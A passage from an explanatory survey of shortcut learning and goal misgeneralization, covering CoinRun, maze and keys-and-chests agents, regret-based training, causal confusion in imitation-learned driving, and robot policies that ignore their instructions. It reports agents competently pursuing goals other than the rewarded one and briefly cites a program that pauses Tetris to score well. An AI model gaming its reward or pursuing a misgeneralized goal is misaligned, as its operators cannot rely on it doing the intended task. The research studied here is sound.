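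A network's design also affects how easily it memorises levels. In a simulated control task, Song and colleagues showed three image networks only the part of the input that varied between levels, so they could succeed only by memorising. The simplest network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, while the deepest could not memorise even two. The deepest also performed best of the three on new CoinRun levels. However, Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks were more biased towards prominent cues, so extra depth seems to help against some shortcuts but not others.

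### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual fixed place at the end of the level, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

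The researchers then trained more agents with the coin at a random position in some of the levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels made the agents far more likely to go for the coin, and randomizing it in more levels helped further.

Counting the coins an agent collects is a poor measure by itself, because an agent that runs from left to right will hit many of them by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may have had some influence on their behavior.

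In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that kept moving right and jumped at random. Over so many levels, a gap of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but it needn't mean that the agent was looking for coins. Armstrong and colleagues favour the explanation that it survived to run into more coins by accident, because it had also learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. They show a level in which the agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin is in view behind the agent.

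The two studies used different baselines, so their figures are not directly comparable. The invisible coin is the better control because it can match the trained agent's skill at staying alive, which a randomly jumping program lacks.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI as a remedy. It compared unrewarded images from 50 new levels with the training data and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the end of the level and getting the coin. An agent that pursued the average of the two collected 65.42% of coins. When a person picked the right candidate, the agent collected 71.70%.

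Another experiment suggests that information about the coin may barely reach the later layers of such an agent. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert when its choice of action was uncertain. The agent rarely did so when it reached a coin in the middle of a level, and mostly did so at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin.

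Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper networks on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. The first received the screen image and switched to the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal activity and switched to the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It seemed to respond to ledges instead, where many of the coins happened to lie. This suggests that the agent's internal activity did not represent the coin, though the helper may have failed to use information that was there.

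### Two parts of one agent

The agents trained by Langosco and colleagues have two parts: an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimate to judge whether a move turned out better or worse than expected. Both parts take input from the same image-processing layers.

To find out what the critic responded to, the researchers collected its estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no detectable difference at any stage.

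To test whether the actor heads for whatever the critic rates highly, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate typically peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back after passing through, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

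The actor thus moved in a particular direction, while the critic's estimates depended on the wall or something near it. Anyone using those estimates to predict where the agent was going would have been wrong, even though the actor had learned from them.

### Cheese, gems and keys

In another Procgen game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the agent went to the corner anyway. The researchers also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner, so the corner was no longer a perfect guide. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

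A further maze experiment removed position as a cue by placing the goal at random. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 tests, not counting those where the only path to the gem led through the line. This looks like a preference for colour over shape, similar to what Scimeca and colleagues found in image classifiers.

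Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out where this preference came from. They noticed that the original test was flawed because the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects in pure colours that stayed visible after shrinking, and used small mazes without dead ends.

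An agent heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time, so reaching an object first in 80% of tests counted as a full preference for it. Most of the 100 agents trained with different random seeds strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line.

The way computers store colour largely explains this behaviour. The agent receives the picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. On a black background, a red line doesn't appear in the green grid, but a yellow gem does. An agent that relies on the green grid will go for the gem, regardless of shape.

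In tests on black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. Those that favoured green also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The choice of grid is arbitrary and depends on the random seed, which makes this a case of underspecification. The choice of grid doesn't explain every preference, though. One agent preferred a green line to a red line but a red line to a yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

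Shape mattered more than colour in the newest experiment of this kind, so neither preference holds generally. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach objects with particular shapes and colours. Many agents trained on one goal object and then another. The researchers then offered each agent pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

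The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In 89.7% of pairs left out of the calculation, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, that feature became more important and the agent learned less about the new feature. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, an early cue similarly suppresses the learning of a later one.

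Keys and chests, another maze game, shows that an agent can also learn to pursue a means to its reward. The agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. They then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

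### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the CoinRun agent as its example. Langosco and colleagues took the term from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which distinguishes it from two other failures.

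An agent can fail in a new situation because it can no longer act competently, or because it competently does the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that must visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. In training, it learned to follow an expert that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles as it followed this partner, and repeatedly incurred penalties. It kept following even though its observations included its past rewards, which indicated that something was wrong.

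A badly chosen reward causes a different kind of failure. The program that paused Tetris did well by the measure its designers had given it. The CoinRun agent was rightly rewarded for taking the coin, but it scores badly by that reward once the coin is moved.

| Failure | Acts competently in the new situation? | Scores well on its reward there? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | No | No | Sphere agent with its view upside down |
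| Badly chosen reward | Yes | Yes | Pausing Tetris |
| Goal misgeneralization | Yes | No | Running past the coin |

Deciding whether behaviour is competent takes some judgement. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path, either that the agent is heading for some goal or that it is following a fixed table of reactions to what is in front of it. If the path is more probable under the first explanation and the reward is low, they classify the behaviour as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 0.999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a path in which the agent wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

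Shah and colleagues add that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning a little extra training or prompting would get it to do the task well. Their definition also covers systems trained without rewards. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown values. Each example included a question to the user about each unknown value before the answer. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?"

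Under both definitions, a "goal" is a description that fits the system's behaviour. Neither definition implies that the system contains a representation of a goal or wants anything, and several descriptions may fit equally well. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" both matched everything the CoinRun agent did until someone made the wall permeable.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its training data contain evidence against that goal. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns rewards for apples and can collect shields against monsters. The researchers trained one agent in games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. It ate some apples in training and never earned a reward for a shield. Yet in games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been eating apples. An agent trained in games of 100 steps,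 which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained in games of 200 steps.

### Seeking out the levels that matter

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels helped, but someone first had to suspect that the agent was relying on the coin's position. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a way for training to find such levels automatically. They call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still do badly on the right one. For example, a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along is distinguishing, unlike one with the coin at the end.

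Ordinary training maximises the average reward over the levels the generator supplies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale the total reward in a level to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that training stops once the agent's average is within ε of the best possible. Their first theorem shows that if distinguishing levels are rare, with a share α no larger than ε, then some policy meets this standard while pursuing the wrong goal in every level.

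For example, let α be 0.01 and ε be 0.02. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average in training, so it passes. If 90% of later levels are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each, its average is more than 0.45 below the best possible. The theorem shows that such a policy can pass, but whether training produces one depends on which rule the network learns more easily.

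The second theorem replaces average reward with regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes this kind of training as a game in which an adversary chooses levels to maximize the agent's regret and the agent learns to minimize it. Under the theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will later earn an average reward within ε of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels.

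An agent that observes the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels. The policy in the example would fail the test because the adversary would give it only distinguishing levels, where its regret is above 0.5.

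The two theorems use the same ε, but the second sets a much harder standard. Coming within 0.02 of the best average leaves room to fail completely in one level out of fifty, while coming within 0.02 of the lowest worst-case regret does not. The second theorem's guarantee holds only if training succeeds, the adversary can reach the distinguishing levels, and the reward is correct in them.

The best possible reward is usually unknown in practice. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret can't be calculated in complex environments, so practical methods use rough estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current average reward in a level from the highest reward it had ever achieved there. For comparison, they also calculated the exact best reward with a program that solved each level.

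The researchers tested two kinds of adversary. One stores levels with high regret and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. The games were mazes with cheese usually in the corner, mazes with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from none to 10%, and trained some agents only on distinguishing levels.

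With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in the corner mazes and in keys and chests, or about 1% in the dish game. With regret-based training, every method led agents to the cheese in the corner mazes when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some methods worked with even fewer. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

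The methods failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the adversary to find. An adversary that only replays levels can't use one that the generator never produced. ACCEL could prevent the failure even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels, but only in versions whose edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. Someone still has to include such an edit among the possible ones.

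Poor estimates of regret caused a different failure. In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, and opens one on average. The estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is about two chests' worth of reward. The adversary therefore skips this level, even though the agent needs to train on levels like it. The problem disappeared with exact regret, so better estimates would probably help.

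If no distinguishing levels are available before an agent is deployed, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as having the agent ask for help. In the CoinRun experiments of Trinh and colleagues, asking for help increased the number of coins collected. But without access to the test levels, none of their methods for choosing when to ask did better than asking at random moments.

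## Driving and robot policies trained on demonstrations

Game-playing agents learn by trial and error, but a car learning to drive that way could crash. Engineers therefore often train cars and robots by imitation learning, in which they record an expert doing a task and train a network to act as the expert did. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, every recorded moment becomes a training example, with the sensor readings as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. Engineers can then measure errors on held-out recordings, as they would for an image classifier.

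This measure misses how a policy's actions change what it observes next, which matters once the policy is in control. A classifier's label, by contrast, has no effect on the next photograph. When a car brakes, the speedometer reading falls, the scene passes more slowly and a light may come on. These changes result from the expert's actions in the recordings, but once the policy is driving, they result from its own actions, including its mistakes.

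### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two imaginary driving networks. One receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recorded demonstrations well. On the road, the second drives well, but the first brakes only when the light is already on, because it treats an effect of braking as the cause.

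Repeating the last action fits recordings well because a driver's actions change slowly. If a camera takes 12 frames a second and the driver starts or stops braking once every five seconds on average, copying the action from the previous frame is right in 59 frames out of 60, or about 98%. The rule fails in the frame where the driver reacts to something, such as a pedestrian, so a car that followed it and set off without braking would never brake.

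De Haan and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave like this by adding the previous action to the input in five tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a simulated one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action.

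All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. But when they controlled the task, the networks that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra number had a lower held-out error than the one without it but earned less reward. The number had a similar effect to the timer in *Sonic*, which let an agent choose its next move without using the rest of the screen.

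De Haan and colleagues take their driving evidence from an earlier experiment by Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), reported in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. Wang's team trained policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, using 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's own navigation system. Each policy received a dashboard camera view and an overhead image of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead image also showed the car's own recent path.

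In the table, perplexity is the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions in held-out data, so lower is better. Distance is how far the policy drove, on average, before the game's own driver had to step in. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the first two rows.

| Overhead image | Recent path shown? | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
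| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North always up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North always up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

If the logarithms are natural ones, the first two perplexities mean the policy typically gave the expert's action a probability of 37% without the history and 43% with it. So the policy with the history predicted the expert better, but it drove only about half as far between interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision figures vary a lot, with a reported spread of ±2.55 without the history and ±5.72 with it, but chance is a less likely explanation because the same pattern appears with both kinds of overhead image. Wang and colleagues also disturbed the expert's driving every 30 seconds to record how it recovered, so a lack of recovery examples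 can't be the whole explanation either.

Masking the misleading input isn't always possible. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) gave driving policies in a simulated town the car's speed, which they need to judge when to brake. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays still in the next frame. The policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues kept speed as an input but also trained the network to predict it from the image, to encourage it to use visual evidence such as a clear road or a green light.

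*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes newer driving networks that still rely on the car's own motion instead of the scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites work in which policies got competitive driving scores using only the car's motion and navigation directions. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a policy uses its cameras.

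### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out which inputs the expert's decisions depend on. They describe an observation as n variables, any subset of which could be the ones that influence the expert, so there are 2ⁿ possibilities. Three variables, such as a pedestrian, a traffic light and the brake light, give eight possibilities, and 30 variables give about a billion.

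The method first trains a single network that contains a policy for every subset of the observed variables. A mask G is a list of n zeros and ones, one for each variable, and the policy for that mask is π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]). X ⊙ G is the observation with the excluded variables set to zero. The network also takes G itself as input so that it can distinguish an excluded variable from one that happens to be zero. Training draws masks at random, so the network learns to predict the expert's action from any subset.

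The second step is to choose a mask. Held-out demonstrations are no help, because a policy that uses the brake light predicts them very well. De Haan and colleagues offer two sources of new evidence:

- **Expert queries.** The researchers run a mixture of the policies to collect situations, pick those where the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do. An empty road with the brake light on would be a good question. Masks score well if their policies match the expert's answers.
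- **Trial runs.** The researchers let the policy for one mask control the whole task and record its total reward. This needs no expert, but it does need a reward and a setting where failure is acceptable.

A billion masks are too many to score separately, so the method gives each variable a weight and estimates a mask's score by adding the weights of the variables it includes. After each trial it updates the weights and favours masks with high estimated scores. If the pedestrian ends up with a weight of 2, the traffic light with 1 and the brake light with −3, the final policy uses the pedestrian and the traffic light and ignores the brake light.

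In the hill and hopping tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right variables. Querying the expert also worked, and took far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the policy gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in the hill task and tens of thousands in the hopping task.

Images don't come with a list of variables, so for the Atari games the researchers first used another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat. Trial runs then offset the harm from the extra number in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but expert queries did not work in any of the games.

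The search also depends on each variable describing only one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the hill task's variables together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They did not try the remedy on realistic driving, where separating a camera image into meaningful variables would be much harder.

### Wrong causes or missing situations

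Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that policies copy past actions but reject the causal diagnosis. Strictly, a confounder is a common cause that distorts the apparent relationship between two variables, but the network in de Haan and colleagues' tests could observe all the relevant variables. With unlimited demonstrations covering every situation, behavioural cloning would learn the right rule, because the data would include many cases where the brake light was on and the expert released the brake. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure to limited data, or to a network that can't represent the expert's rule, and conclude that feedback from the policy's own actions makes it worse.

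One error can lead to many more. Suppose a policy makes an error with probability ε at each of T steps. If each error affects only one step, the expected number of errors is Tε. But if an error takes the car into situations the expert never recorded, the policy may also go wrong at every later step, and the expected number rises to about T²ε in the worst case. With an ε of 0.001 and 100 steps, the expected number rises from 0.1 to 10.

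De Haan and colleagues' own results partly support this view, since some of the networks with the extra input caught up after more demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues concede that a truly hidden common cause would do harm even with unlimited data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) addresses that case. For the brake light, the practical difference is whether to remove an input or collect the missing situations.

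A newer experiment favours the second diagnosis. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions changed each time. The robot had to use past images to track how many buttons it had pressed. To try to help, the researchers also trained the network to report that number.

The extra training improved the network's count on held-out expert recordings. But on the robot's own runs, the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had apparently learned to infer the count from patterns that held only in the expert's recordings. The researchers had supplied the right variable, so a wrong choice of variable can't explain the drop.

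Mark and colleagues also found that history does less harm when a policy predicts a longer sequence of actions at once. For policies that predicted 50 actions, the error in the count was 2.9 times as large on the policy's own runs as on the expert's recordings, compared with 7.2 times for those that predicted 10. Their remedy uses a vision-language model to pick out images of a few key moments, such as when the robot presses a button, and gives the policy these images instead of the full history. Many different histories then produce similar inputs, so the demonstrations cover more of what the policy will encounter. On real robots, this gave a 70% higher success rate than the best alternative they tested, although someone has to specify which events matter for each task.

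### Robots that go by the camera angle

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers build most of them from a model already trained on pictures and text, hoping the policy will keep that model's ability to connect words with objects.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that instructions can have little effect on what a robot does. They told three generalist policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, and all three went to pick up a Coke can. The policies had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines over a million robot recordings from many separate projects. The spoon task came from one project and the can task from another.

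The way researchers assembled the collection encourages this. Each project tends to have its own cameras, rooms and objects, and most include fewer than ten tasks. Only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks appear in more than one project's data. The look of the scene therefore reveals which project a recording came from, which narrows down the task.

Xing and colleagues derive a formula for how strongly relevant factors are associated with irrelevant ones in such a collection. Here u is a relevant factor, such as the object to pick up, and v is an irrelevant one, such as the viewpoint. The collection consists of two equally large sub-datasets that share no values of u or v, and u and v are independent within each.

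The derivation uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A factor with one possible value has an entropy of 0, and one with eight equally likely values has an entropy of 3. For the whole collection, the uncertainty about u has two parts: one bit for which sub-dataset a recording came from, plus the average uncertainty within the sub-datasets. The same holds for v:

H(u) = 1 + [H(u₁) + H(u₂)]/2

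H(v) = 1 + [H(v₁) + H(v₂)]/2

The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. The viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from, and nothing more, since the factors are independent within each sub-dataset. So I(u, v) = 1. Xing and colleagues normalise this by dividing 2I by the total entropy. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, then H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2, and the result is

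2I / [H(u) + H(v)] = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

If each sub-dataset has one object and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the formula gives 1, so the viewpoint determines the object. If each has eight objects and eight viewpoints, all equally common, all four entropies are 3 bits, C is 12, and the formula gives 0.25.

The viewpoint still reveals one bit in the second case, but that bit is less useful for choosing the object. With one object per sub-dataset, a policy can choose the right object every time from the viewpoint alone. With eight, a policy that used only the viewpoint would be right one time in eight, so training strongly favors using the instruction.

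Sharing objects between the sub-datasets reduces the mutual information itself. If half the recordings in each showed the same third object, the viewpoint would give only half a bit of information about the object. Xing and colleagues give a general bound for overlapping sub-datasets, but their proof works only if the shared values are equally common in both. Suppose both contain the same two tasks and two viewpoints, but the first task and first viewpoint each make up 90% of one sub-dataset and 10% of the other. The bound then gives a mutual information of zero, although task and viewpoint match in 82% of recordings, compared with 50% if they were unrelated.

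### Testing the formula on robots

The formula describes only the data, so Xing and colleagues ran experiments to see how networks trained on such data behave. In a simulator, a robot arm had to put a bowl on a plate. One sub-dataset combined some bowl positions with one range of camera angles, and the other combined different positions with a different range. In a crossed test, they then showed each set of positions from the other set's range of angles.

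The experiments tested π0, a large vision-language-action model already trained on robot data, a smaller model called MiniVLA, and a policy that received no instruction. When the sub-datasets had little variety, all three relied completely on the camera angle and never succeeded in the crossed test. A wider range of angles, or ranges that were closer together, reduced this reliance in all three. More bowl positions helped the two models that received instructions but not the third.

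More variety can also make the problem worse. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, MiniVLA's success in the crossed test dropped to zero. The formula assumes that task and viewpoint are independent within each sub-dataset, which was no longer true because each viewpoint now identified a single task.

They then trained π0 to pick up one of two bags with a real robot arm. Both bags were always on the table, but all 20 demonstrations for one bag came from the left camera and all 20 for the other came from the right. The crossed tests asked for each bag while using the other bag's camera. People watched videos of these tests and gave each attempt a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly went for the wrong bag, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

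| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.60 | 20% |
| Plus a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Each condition had only ten trials, so the figures are rough. Adding the third object also added demonstrations, which may account for some of its benefit. The generated images involved no new demonstrations, so their effect is better evidence that the benefit comes from breaking the link between camera and task.

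Another remedy uses a program to cut the target object out of each image, fill the gap and paste in an object from the other sub-dataset. This lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. Xing and colleagues did not show that any of these methods works on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment.

A short argument in *APT* (2026) explains why training puts so little pressure on a policy to use the instruction. If a is the action, o the image and ℓ the instruction, then

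H(a | o) − H(a | o, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | o).

The left side is how much the instruction can improve the best possible prediction of the action. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is once the image is known. If two instructions are equally common and the image gives no hint, the right side is 1 bit. If the image identifies the instruction with 99% certainty, the right side is 0.08 bits, so a policy can ignore the instruction with almost no increase in training loss.

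### Same demonstrations, different models

Models trained on the same demonstrations behave differently, so the data can't be the whole explanation. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulated bowl experiment with more models. They trained each model on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then gave it each task's instruction with the other task's viewpoint. They counted an attempt as a shortcut if the robot went for the bowl position that matched the viewpoint.

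When the viewpoints differed most, MiniVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5 took the shortcut in 99 to 100% of crossed tests. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never took it, but succeeded in only 10% of the tests. Gerigk and colleagues then replaced the part of SmolVLA that processes images and text. Most replacements made it worse, including the one that scored highest on general vision-language benchmarks.

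Changing the instruction made almost no difference to where three of the models reached, even though it is the only input meant to specify the task. Any designer would list the instruction among the things these policies observe, so leaving it unused is a different failure from that of the X-ray networks, which used a hospital signature that nobody had listed.

To see where in the network this happens, Gerigk and colleagues developed a measure called the action margin. They recorded the activity in the final layer from which the model produces its actions, and averaged it separately for each of the two training combinations. For a crossed input, let h be the activity, c_task the average for the combination with the same instruction, and c_cue the average for the one with the same viewpoint. The action margin is

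m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖,

where ‖ ‖ is distance. If the two averages are 10 units apart, and h is 8 units from c_task and 2 from c_cue, the margin is 0.6. A positive margin means that the activity is closer to that of the task the viewpoint suggests.

Researchers can compute the measure without running a robot, by pairing existing images with the other instruction. It ranked 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference by shortcut use in a similar order to the behavioural tests (a rank correlation of 0.83). However, researchers must first identify the suspected cue.

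The researchers combined the margin with attention knockout. Attention lets one part of these models draw information from another. A knockout blocks attention at one layer between the part that produces actions and a single source, such as the image or the instruction. If the margin falls, that source had been pushing the action towards the shortcut.

In the three models examined this way, the image pushed the action towards the shortcut in the early layers. In SmolVLA, information from the instruction largely reversed this push in later layers. In models more prone to the shortcut, the instruction had only a weak corrective effect or pushed the action further towards the shortcut.

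### Making the visual cue unreliable

Gerigk and colleagues propose a remedy called task scrubbing, which makes the image a less reliable guide to the task during training. They add a small classifier that learns to predict the current task from the visual features. The layers that produce those features receive the same training signal in reverse, so they learn to make the classifier fail, but they must still support the right actions. The total loss is L_action + w·L_task, where w sets the strength of the extra signal.

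The table gives results for the largest viewpoint difference, averaged over three training runs, before and after scrubbing.

| Model | Shortcut in crossed tests | Success in crossed tests | Success on training combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

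The average for π0.5 combines two runs in which scrubbing worked with a third in which it left the shortcut at about 90%. On a real robot that had to move a cup left or right, a version of SmolVLA with an older image-and-text component followed the cup's colour and the background in every crossed test. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction in every one. The robot result comes from a single training run with and without scrubbing.

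Scrubbing doesn't delete the cue, since a linear probe could still read the task from the visual features after training. Gerigk and colleagues attribute scrubbing's effect to the features changing throughout training, which made the instruction the steadier signal to learn from. Penalising attention to the image was less effective. With the penalty, the instruction dominated the researchers' measure of influence in every model, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed tests and π0.5 in 79%.

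The method needs a task label for every demonstration, and the experiments used at most two tasks. Gerigk and colleagues also chose w for each model based partly on the model's success in crossed tests. A developer who didn't know the cue could not run those tests, and the researchers don't yet have a reliable way to set w without them.

### When the instruction itself is the shortcut

A robot policy can use its instruction and still fail to locate the object it names. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on simulated tasks in which a robot must pick up a named object. When they swapped the positions of that object and another, five of the models reached almost exclusively for the place where the named object had been in training.

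This could mean the models were following either the scene or the instruction, so Zhang and colleagues then kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. Three models, including SmolVLA, still went to the location for the scene's original task. The other three, π0, π0.5 and a variant of π0, mostly went to where the requested object had been in its own training scenes. These three used the instruction to choose a location from training rather than to find the object in the current image.

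SmolVLA followed the scene here, but it did not follow the viewpoint in Gerigk and colleagues' experiment. π0 used the instruction here but disregarded it in theirs. A model's resistance to one shortcut in one training set is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave with other shortcuts or training sets.

Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at π0.5, which sometimes did reach the moved object. The instruction can affect the model's actions through the image, by changing how the model processes it to guide the arm, or it can directly reach the part of the model that produces actions. By a strict count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model could therefore locate the object and was using that information, but the direct route usually overrode it.

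With the direct route blocked, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts in the original scenes, so ordinary tests would not reveal that this route was harmful. Zhang and colleagues' remedy strengthens the effect of the image route and subtracts that of the direct route each time the model generates a movement. Without further training, it raised success on one set of tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

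## Answer order and sentence position in language models

Some of the robot policies that Zhang and colleagues tested reached for the place where an object had been during training. Language models can similarly rely on position in a text. Someone who writes a multiple-choice question usually thinks of the options as a set, and someone who gives a model a passage thinks of it as a collection of facts. But the model receives the options or facts in a particular order, and designers seldom list that order among the things the model observes.

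### Answers in the first sentence

Early question-answering models received a passage and a question, and picked the words in the passage where the answer started and ended. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, tested what such models learn when the answer is always in the same place. They used SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, and kept only the 28,263 training questions (out of 87,599) whose answer was in the first sentence.

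The table gives results for BERT. F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100, measure how much the words a model picks overlap with the right answer.

| Training questions | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere | All test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-sentence answers only | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
| The same, with a correction | 85.2 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
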